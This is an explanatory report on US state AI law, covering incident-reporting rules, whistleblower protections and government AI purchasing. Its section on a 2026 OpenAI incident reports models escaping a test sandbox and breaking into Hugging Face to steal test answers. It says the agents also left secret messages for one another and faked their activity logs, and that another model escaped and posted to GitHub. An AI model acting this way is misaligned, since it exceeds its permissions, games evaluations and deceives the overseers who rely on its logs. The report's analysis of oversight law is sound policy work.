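A car crash is easy to recognise. The frontier laws had to define an event that had barely happened yet, and the California Legislature chose four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authority, and death or bodily injury results
- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- the developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
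- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York and Illinois adopted the same four kinds of incident. Three of them cover only incidents that have already caused harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first kind. If a model escaped control and destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone, the loss would fall short of the billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophic risk. The developer would have to report it only if the model had also been deceptive in the way the fourth kind describes.

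The statutes define neither "loss of control" nor "deceptive techniques". Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, and Illinois has the same exclusion. Stock-market losses after an AI accident therefore do not count toward the dollar threshold for property damage.

### When the clock starts, and who receives the report

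The laws differ most in how soon a developer must report an incident and how sure it must be that one occurred. Governor Hochul had proposed that New York copy California, which allows 15 days and requires a report only once an incident has definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In a late concession to legislative leaders, she accepted a 72-hour deadline and a lower standard of certainty. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, had the same deadline and standard.

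The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although CSIS's comparison lists 15 days. The act's incident section sets no later start date, so the duty begins when the act takes effect, which is 1 January 2027 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
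|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | "Discovering" the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
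| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Open to public-records requests | No | No | No |

A developer might argue that "discovering" an incident, the term in California's statute, happens only when its investigation ends, and the statute doesn't limit how long that may take. Illinois closes this gap by starting the reporting period when the developer learns the facts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) joins its two starting points with "or" and doesn't specify that the earlier one governs. The second starting point would have little purpose if a company could ignore it and wait for a formal determination, so a court would probably apply whichever came first.

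A developer must report within 24 hours if it discovers that a critical safety incident has put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report goes to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police. In all three states the 24 hours start at discovery, including the two where reasonable belief starts the deadline for the ordinary report. The rule applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred, so a model that looks dangerous but has not hurt or deceived anyone does not trigger it.

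The reports are short. On the state forms, developers give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. They may amend a report when they learn more but do not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the victim of an attack could tell the state even if the developer did not. Officials must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

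Officials may still share confidential reports with one another. According to the text of the reporting section on CounselStack, California's emergency office or attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security. Illinois has a similar rule. New York's office may also share developers' summaries of the risks from internal use, but the sharing clauses in the other two states do not mention these summaries. The DMV posts collision reports publicly, whereas none of the three laws requires anyone to notify the public.

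### One incident under all three laws

Suppose a large developer's frontier model runs the cooling system of a chemical plant in Ohio for a customer, and an incident begins at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027.

- **Hour 0, Monday 9 a.m.** The model ignores an order to stop and locks the operators out. Two workers suffer burns. The developer does not know yet, so no clock is running.
- **Hour 6, Monday 3 p.m.** The customer calls and sends logs that show the refused commands and the injuries. These facts support a reasonable belief that a loss of control caused bodily injury. The 72-hour clocks start in New York and Illinois.
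- **Hour 10, Monday 7 p.m.** Engineers find that the model also controls a second plant and is behaving in the same way. Workers there are in imminent danger, so the developer has until 7 p.m. on Tuesday to alert a suitable authority, probably the local fire service or police.
- **Hour 78, Thursday 3 p.m.** The reports to New York's office and to both Illinois recipients are due.
- **Hour 120, Saturday 9 a.m.** The investigation rules out a faulty valve and confirms that the model caused the injuries.

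California's deadline depends on which of these moments counts as discovery. If it was the customer's call, the report is due on Tuesday 16 March. If it was the end of the investigation, the developer has until Sunday 21 March, almost three weeks after the accident. A company that wanted to delay could also argue that it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident on Monday evening and so had no 24-hour duty, though a cautious company would call the fire service at once.

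The plant's location makes little difference. New York's act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and its incident rule does not require the harm to happen there. California's and Illinois's rules likewise cover any critical safety incident involving one of the developer's frontier models. All three states would receive reports about an accident in Ohio, but Ohio's government might learn of it only from the authority that took the emergency call.

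### The OpenAI incident of 2026

The first serious test of California's rule came in its seventh month. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models, one of them unreleased, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an isolated environment without internet access. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

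OpenAI published its account of the hack voluntarily. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The article does not mention him specifying which requirement was not met.

The first three kinds of incident plainly did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Only the fourth kind, deception, could have applied. Shortly after the disclosure, Arnold and Llerena analyzed the definition of that kind for the legal research institute LawAI in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) and found every element open to dispute.

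The public accounts did not make clear whether the models had hidden anything from OpenAI or had simply used every means available to finish the task. Better evidence appeared in late August, after Snow had testified. Investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like using a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring.

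The law excludes deception only when the purpose of the evaluation is to elicit it, which is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing the ability to hack, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the test did not anticipate an attack on a real company.

The remaining requirement, that the behaviour demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the one they judged hardest to meet. Stealing test answers is far less harmful than causing 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. One could argue that the incident still met the requirement, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. But the statute does not specify the baseline for measuring the increase, or how one event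 demonstrates it. With the August evidence, this is the element most likely to have been missing. No court has ruled on it, and until one does, the developer makes the first judgment about whether its own incident counts.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the earlier one, SB 1047, would have covered the hack, which is plausible but not certain. SB 1047 would have required developers to report when a model acted on its own without a user's request, or when their controls failed critically, even if no deception was involved. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

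The hack was one of several incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents. New York and Illinois will start using the same definition in January, so their rules will have the same gap.

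### Should the definition be wider?

Under the present definition, a developer must report only after it establishes that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has risen. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is the wrong order, because officials need the report to find out whether either is true. If developers had to report only mass casualties, the state would learn little that it could not read in the news. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and of events that reveal unexpected abilities in biology or hacking or show that safeguards have failed. They also want more attention to unreleased models, which are often a company's most capable and may run with fewer safeguards.

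A wider definition would achieve little if reports still contained as little as they do now. Officials could not tell from a date and a short statement how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether it had seen warning signs. Even the outside investigators could not answer all of these questions. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose giving agencies the power to investigate and to set more detailed reporting rules.

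On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed the year before. The request, described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and officials could apply it without deciding whether a model was deceptive, but it would miss other warning signs. KQED describes a separate case, disclosed by OpenAI the same week, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI's definition would not cover this case if the model could not have compromised another organisation's confidential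 information.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the matter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites a technology executive, Darren Kimura, who doubts that competitors could absorb the costs as easily as a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI acknowledged that its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The objection about cost carries some weight against compulsory monitoring and security standards, which need engineers and computing power, but much less against a duty to fill in a short form after an incident.

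A spokesperson for California's emergency office defended the current limits, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". Large companies face attempted intrusions all the time, and a small office that received a report on each one might miss an important report. A company that must report whatever its tests reveal also has a reason to test less. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this risk and suggest minimum standards for testing, periodic reports for less urgent events, and anonymised totals that do not single out the company that tests most thoroughly.

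Disengagement reports support part of the sceptics' case. They covered a common event that each company defined for itself, and companies looked better if they counted fewer. Collision reports were more reliable because other people can check the evidence a crash leaves, and because companies had to report a crash regardless of what it implied about future risk. Legislators could likewise require developers of frontier models to report whenever a model left the environment meant to contain it, entered a computer system without authorization or altered the records used to monitor it, whether or not anyone was hurt. If developers could send a brief notice within 72 hours and a full account some weeks later, their engineers could deal with the emergency first. Officials would still have to use the reported facts to separate serious cases from trivial ones.

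In September, Governor Newsom responded to the incidents by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order did not amend SB 53, whose four definitions only the legislature can change. Attorney General Rob Bonta has separately announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack.

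### What California has received

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. Its page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains what to submit but doesn't give the number of reports received. As of early December 2026, the office had not yet published its first summary.

The office must send this summary to the legislature and the governor each year, starting on 1 January 2027, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

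The total may well be zero, which would be hard to interpret. It could mean that no critical safety incident occurred, that developers read the definition narrowly, or that someone broke the law. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, called it "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The office cannot settle the question by itself because it has no power to inspect companies' records, but an employee who has seen the incident logs could.

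## Which workers are protected when they report AI dangers?

If a frontier developer hides an incident or misstates a test result, state officials will probably learn of it only from someone who works there. That person risks dismissal, a lawsuit for breach of confidentiality or the loss of company shares. California, Illinois and Connecticut now limit those risks for some employees of frontier developers. New York has no such rule for AI, although its general labour law covers more people than California's.

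### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reasonably believes something violates the law and reports it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The statute does not cover a report about something dangerous but legal.

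That gap matters for AI because few laws govern how a company builds or tests a model. The California Report on frontier AI, in a passage quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. The release might put the public at risk without breaking any law.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the committee that existing law was enough, citing protections for employees who report unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They argued that tying protection to illegal conduct gives everyone a clear line, since researchers often disagree about which experiments are risky. A clear line does help both sides, but neither law fits a model that could help a stranger make a pathogen, because rules on working conditions mainly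 concern dangers to staff and Sarbanes-Oxley mainly concerns fraud against shareholders.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

William Saunders worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and resigned in February 2024. That September he told a US Senate hearing that departing employees would lose all their equity in the company unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it. He testified that employees could also "not tell anybody that you'd signed this agreement", according to the nonprofit newsroom San Francisco Public Press.

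The news site Vox had published the terms in May 2024. OpenAI responded that it had never taken back vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise. In June, Saunders and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to give up such agreements. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

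Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager. The developer may still ask them not to criticise it in public, because the law does not protect disclosures to the press. The ban does not mention former employees, so it is unclear whether it covers reports made after someone leaves. The San Francisco Public Press points out that SB 53 does not mention taking back equity either, though a court might treat that as retaliation if the company did it because of a protected report.

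### California's protections

The main provision is section 1107.1 of the Labor Code (FindLaw, 2026). It took effect on 1 January 2026 and binds every frontier developer, but only large ones must set up an internal reporting channel.

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), finds the boundaries of this group unclear. The theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, so the group might include everyone who works on information security. On a narrow reading, it might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. The institute expects that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are covered, but no court has decided the point.

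A covered employee may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53's rules for developers, or activities that put the public in "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk. The activities do not have to be illegal, and nobody has to have been hurt yet. But the danger must meet the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee who foresees 49 deaths does not qualify, and neither does one who foresees hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. The institute worries that employees who cannot estimate the harm so precisely will stay silent.

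Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate. The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, although it receives developers' incident reports. Employees can report violations of the law to that office under the general statute.

Officials may be able to do little about a reported danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Covered employees may use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, and according to the Assembly committee, officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests.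 The institute's finding that reports to the attorney general have no guarantee of confidentiality is therefore too strong for hotline calls.

Large frontier developers must provide a channel through which covered employees can report anonymously to the company. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

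An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but must meet the higher standard of reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and dismissed them. The institute notes that the law does not expressly bar a company from trying to identify the person, which may be easy if only a few people knew about the problem.

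Every frontier developer must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can keep a notice posted in the workplace, give an equivalent notice to new staff and send one periodically to remote workers. Alternatively, it can send each covered employee a written notice every year and obtain an acknowledgement. Without a notice, employees may not know that the law applies to their employer. In January 2026 the institute could identify only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, from public information about training.

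An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues if the employee shows reasonable cause. In deciding, the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins may also recover legal fees.

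These remedies are worth more than the state's fine. The institute puts the maximum administrative penalty for retaliation at $10,000, compared with $1 million for a large developer that breaches SB 53's publication rules.

### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois copied most of California's text, including the monthly updates, which Davis Wright Tremaine mistakenly presents as an Illinois addition. The Illinois General Assembly added the state's emergency agency to the list of recipients of workers' reports but left out California's provisions on legal fees, the burden of proof and temporary court orders. Employees cannot sue under the act itself.

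An Illinois employee may nevertheless be better protected, because the state's general Whistleblower Act is broader than California's. It protects any employee who tells a government agency or supervisor, in good faith, about a practice that poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The practice can be legal, and the danger need not be catastrophic. Employees can sue under that act, and SB 315 amends it to cover reports of violations of the new AI law. For Illinois employees, the AI-specific section therefore mainly adds the internal channel, the notices and the limits on contracts.

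SB 315 appears to contain a drafting mistake on confidentiality. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from freedom-of-information requests, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers how the act relates to other laws. The intention is clear enough, but employees might have to depend on a court to correct the reference.

Connecticut's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), uses the same computing and revenue thresholds but provides weaker protection. Its definition of catastrophic risk omits models that evade their developer's control, so a covered employee worried about loss of control would have to connect it to a weapon, a cyberattack or a serious crime. The act also requires companies to give "reasonable" updates instead of monthly ones.

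Connecticut's act forbids a developer to make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that allows managers to discipline employees for reporting certain catastrophic risks. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) summarises this as a ban on the discipline itself. A company that dismissed someone without relying on any policy could argue that it had not broken this provision, although a court might reject such a literal reading.

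CBIA, Connecticut's main business association, objects in its summary *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that the state already had robust protections for employees who raise safety concerns. It says it worked with lawmakers to limit the scope of the new protections.

| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut SB 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2026; internal channel by 1 January 2027 |
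| Who may report a catastrophic danger under the AI provision | Covered employees | Covered employees | Covered employees |
| Outside recipients listed | Attorney general, federal authorities | Attorney general, emergency agency, federal authorities | None for reports of catastrophic danger |
| Updates through the internal channel | Monthly | Monthly | "Reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Employee lawsuit; fine of up to $10,000 | Employee lawsuit under the general Whistleblower Act | Attorney general; up to $1,000 per violation, plus court orders |

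Connecticut's fine is tiny for a company with revenue above $500 million, but unlike the civil penalties in the California and Illinois frontier laws, it expressly applies to a large developer that fails to set up the reporting channel.

### New York has no AI whistleblower rule

Sources disagree about whether New York's RAISE Act protects whistleblowers. CSIS reports that legislators removed whistleblower protections that were in an early version. An alert by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists such protections among the features that Illinois shares with both California and New York, although the entry compares Illinois's protections only with California's.

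CSIS is right, because the amendment published by the New York State Senate repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with ten sections, none of them on whistleblowers. The confusion probably comes from earlier drafts. In May 2025, Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described a ban on retaliation in the bill then before the legislature. The California Assembly committee also credited the act with protecting employees and contractors, but its analysis linked to version A of the bill, and version B became law.

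New York's general labour law fills much of the gap. Since the state widened it in October 2021, an employee who reports a concern needs only a reasonable belief that the employer has broken the law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to the public, with no threshold of 50 deaths. *New York Governor Signs Whistleblower Legislation* (Popovich, 2021) explains that the law also covers former employees, and the bill's sponsor, quoted in the Central New York Business Journal, says it covers independent contractors. New Yorkers still lack a guaranteed anonymous channel inside the company, with monthly updates and quarterly reports to the board.

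An employee's protection depends largely on where they work. California's Labor Code covers people whose employment contracts fall under California law. The whistleblower bills introduced in Congress would cover workers in every state.

### The late amendments to SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final vote, limited the protection to covered employees. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that the law gives a misleading impression of broad protection. It reported that the law excludes thousands of junior and mid-level staff and protects reports only after harm has occurred, unless the worker predicts a catastrophe.

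The claim about timing is mostly wrong, because Section 1107.1 protects reports of a danger, which exists before anyone is hurt. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the newsroom that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The statute requires reasonable cause, not proof, but her complaint about the size of the threshold is fair.

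The claim about excluded staff is partly right. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves the general statute, so any employee of a frontier developer may report a violation of SB 53. A large developer now violates SB 53 if it ignores its own published framework. An accountant or a salesperson at a large developer could therefore now safely report the California Report's example of a release that breaches company policy. They have no such protection if the framework is too vague to breach or does not address the danger.

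The critics are right about contractors. According to the Assembly committee's own analysis, the amendments left red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and outside auditors without protection. Developers rely on outsiders for much of this work. Federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways cover contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and so did SB 1047. Similarly, an earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly counted contractors and unpaid advisers as employees, but SB 315 does not.

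Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the compromise, saying that companies feared exposure of their trade secrets and that protecting too many people would increase the number who might abuse the protection. Those concerns are a reason to restrict who may receive a report, which SB 53 already does by leaving out the press and the public, but a weaker reason to exclude contractors who have already seen the same secrets as employees. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* praises the law's internal channel and workplace notices, but warns that its narrow scope may discourage employees with reasonable concerns.

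### An evaluator and a contractor

A hypothetical large developer in San Francisco tests whether a new model can give expert help in making a pathogen. In its framework, the developer promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above a certain threshold. Ana, a staff safety evaluator, and Ben, a self-employed red-teamer, notice that the testing software cuts off the model's longer answers. When they correct the fault, the model scores above the threshold. Their manager keeps the old score and schedules the release without the safeguards.

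Ana is almost certainly a covered employee. Before the release, she can report the danger to the attorney general or through the anonymous channel, even if the company has not broken any law. After the release, she can also report that the company ignored its framework and published a misleading test result. If the company dismisses her a week after she reports, the timing will help her show that her report contributed to the decision, and she can ask a judge to intervene while her case continues. SB 53 does not protect her if she goes to a newspaper instead.

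Ben has the same evidence and almost no protection. Neither section 1107.1 nor the general statute covers independent contractors, so the developer could end his contract the day after he writes to the attorney general. SB 53's limits on confidentiality agreements do not cover him either. If he has long worked full-time for the developer, he could argue that he is an employee, an argument the Institute for Law & AI considers possible. Using the public form for critical safety incidents would have little effect, because nothing on the statutory list has happened yet.

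In New York, Ben could rely on the general labour law, provided that he reasonably believed the release posed a substantial and specific danger.

### Complaints and cases so far

As of early December 2026, no complaint or lawsuit under the AI provisions of California or Connecticut appears to be public. Connecticut's protections are only two months old, and Illinois's have not yet taken effect. Reports to a company or to California's attorney general are confidential, so workers may have come forward without any public record. A retaliation lawsuit would normally appear in court records, unless the parties settled before filing or their contract required private arbitration.

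The California attorney general's first yearly summary, due from 1 January 2027, will give only a partial count of workers' reports. It must cover reports from covered employees that the attorney general has reviewed, but it need not include reports that stayed inside a company or an ordinary employee's report of a violation under the general statute.

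## What do US states and cities require of the AI they buy and use?

Purchasing rules bind only companies that choose to sell to the government, while the frontier laws bind developers whether or not they do business with the state. The government writes conditions into its contracts, such as a duty to disclose test results, and vendors accept them to make the sale. If a vendor breaks the conditions, the government can withhold payment or end the contract, so it needs no new power to impose fines. Governments can also order their own staff to assess a system before using it, to list it publicly, or not to use it at all.

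These rules reach products that no computing threshold covers, such as a small model that flags benefit claims as fraudulent. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls government purchasing the first line of defence for responsible AI in the public sector. The Federation identified more than 1,000 AI contracts in California, Utah and Florida alone. It reports that in standard purchasing, agencies consider cost, the vendor's qualifications and compliance with existing rules, so they may never ask about bias testing or how a model reaches its decisions.

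### Buyer and regulator

The Constitution limits state regulation in two ways. Courts read the Commerce Clause as forbidding states to discriminate against trade from other states or burden it too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Federal statutes can also preempt state law. Both limits are looser when a state spends or earns its own money. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court let South Dakota give its own residents priority for cement from a state-owned plant during a shortage, because a state that takes part in a market may choose its customers as a private company would. Lawyers call this the market participant doctrine.

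When a federal statute is involved, courts ask whether Congress meant to restrict states as buyers or only as regulators. In 1993, the Supreme Court allowed a Massachusetts agency cleaning up Boston Harbor to require its contractors to accept a union agreement that ruled out strikes, since a private developer could have made the same demand to get the job finished. The Court had struck down a Wisconsin rule in 1986 that barred the state from buying from any company that broke federal labour law three times in five years, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct unrelated to the goods.

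A city that requires a benefits chatbot to pass an accuracy test is making sure that the product it buys works, which puts it close to the Boston case. If the city refused to deal with any company that sells facial recognition to anyone, it would be closer to the Wisconsin case. No court appears to have applied this distinction to AI purchasing yet. Congress could override the protection by stating clearly that a preemption law covers state purchasing, although President Trump, in his executive order of December 2025, told his advisers to leave state procurement out of the law they were drafting.

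### California's two executive orders

Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 on 6 September 2023. The order told agencies to write reports and guidelines on generative AI, start pilot projects and train staff, according to the summary in AGORA's *California Executive Order N-12-23 (State use of GenAI)*. Purchasing guidelines followed in March 2024. The California Department of Technology's *GenAI Guidelines* (2024) are interim guidance, with a trial period until 1 July 2024 and a final policy planned for 2025.

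California's AI guidelines are not wholly optional, although StateScoop's *'Tools, not rules'* took its headline from the soft tone of their launch. The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 24-01* connects the guidelines to the state's administrative and contracting manuals, which agencies must follow.

The second order, N-5-26, issued on 30 March 2026, concerns the vendors themselves. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave two departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting. A vendor would attest to and explain its safeguards against illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights. The order does not require anyone to test whether the safeguards work. The California Governor's Office's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom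 signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) presents it as a way to make sure that companies meet strong standards, but the order does less than that. The recommendations do not appear to be public as of early December 2026.

Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls California's order "legally modest in its ambition". Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) says the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts. The order does bind the agencies that report to the governor, but vendors will have no new obligations to the state until an agency puts a certification into a contract.

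Two parts of the order could weaken California's claim to be acting as a buyer. Its preamble praises procurement as a tool "to shape market behavior", which an opponent would quote as evidence that the state was regulating. The order also calls for ways to keep state bodies from contracting with companies that a court has found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. That resembles Wisconsin's rule, if the violation need not involve the product being sold. But Wisconsin lost largely because federal labour law had its own system of remedies. The resemblance would matter much more if Congress enacted such a system for AI, which it has not done.

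Under the order, if the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk, California's chief information security officer reviews the label. If the officer finds it improper, the two departments must issue guidance so that agencies can keep buying from the company.

### One purchase in California

A California department might want a chatbot that explains disability benefits to the public. Before making the purchasing request, its staff must describe the problem they want to solve and talk to the employees who would work with the tool.

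The department's chief information officer next completes a risk assessment and rates the project as low, moderate or high risk. If the rating is moderate or high, the department consults the California Department of Technology before continuing. A chatbot that the public relies on for advice about their income would be hard to rate as low risk. The California Department of Technology's *GenAI toolkit* has separate modules on choosing a use, assessing its risks and running the purchase.

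Bidders must disclose any generative AI in what they are offering and describe it on a state fact sheet. Otherwise, a department could buy AI without noticing, because it often comes as a feature of ordinary office software. The department then prepares its data and tests the model, ideally with questions claimants actually ask, before opening the chatbot to the public.

After a generative AI tool launches, one member of the executive team is responsible for continuously monitoring and evaluating it. Fox Rothschild's *GenAI and Public Sector Procurement in California* lists this among the duties that apply even when generative AI is incidental to a purchase. Others include mandatory training for executives and purchasing staff and a yearly review of employee training and policy. If a chatbot starts to misstate a filing deadline, for example, that executive should find out and have the vendor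 correct it. The contract determines how quickly the vendor must respond. The guidelines create no public record of such failures comparable to the collision reports that California posts for self-driving cars.

The chatbot would probably not appear in the state's inventory of high-risk systems either, because that inventory covers systems that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace an official's decision about someone. The chatbot only explains the rules, although a claimant who believes a wrong answer can still lose benefits. If the department later used the chatbot to recommend which claims to approve, it would have to report it.

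### Connecticut, New York and Texas

Connecticut's Public Act 23-16 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2023) requires the Department of Administrative Services to publish a yearly inventory of every AI system that state agencies use. Each entry gives the system's name and vendor, what it does, whether it makes or supports decisions, and whether it had an impact assessment before the agency started using it. Since 1 February 2024, the executive and judicial branches have needed such an assessment before they start using an AI system, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 1103* (2023). The department must also keep assessing systems already in use.

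All of these assessments test for unlawful discrimination or disparate impact, which occurs when a rule or system burdens a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it. A system that gave everyone equally bad advice could therefore pass.

New York passed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act in 2024, then cut it back. According to StateScoop's *New York automation bill would limit state agency use of AI*, the original version would have required agencies to disclose their automated decision systems, including those already in use. It also included meaningful human review for certain government functions, impact assessments sent to the governor and legislature, and protections for employees, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2024 and a rewritten version on 14 February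 2025. The rewrite dropped the general requirements for human review and impact assessments, and relied on disclosure and a central inventory instead.

*New York's LOADinG Act*, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, criticises the act's employment protections. As enacted, the act barred agencies from using automated systems in ways that displace workers, transfer their duties or reduce their pay. Those clauses may preserve some human checking, because people keep doing the work, but they protect jobs even when the software is more accurate than the worker.

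Under the current *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 103-F*2*, the state's Office of Information Technology Services posts the inventory every 30 December. Agencies must submit their information at least 60 days earlier, and the office may withhold some of it.

SB 1964, one of two relevant laws Texas passed in 2025, has been in force since 1 September 2025. It covers "heightened scrutiny" systems, which make consequential decisions about people or are a controlling factor in such decisions. The state's Department of Information Resources sets minimum standards for these systems. Agencies must document known security risks and performance measures before they deploy a system and whenever they materially change it. An agency or its vendor must also assess the system's limitations and the risk of unlawful harm. The department writes a code of ethics that also covers local governments.

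The other Texas law, HB 149, has required government agencies since 1 January 2026 to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It forbids government bodies to use AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them worse as a result. They also may not identify individuals from biometric data or images collected online without consent if this would infringe their rights.

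### City rules

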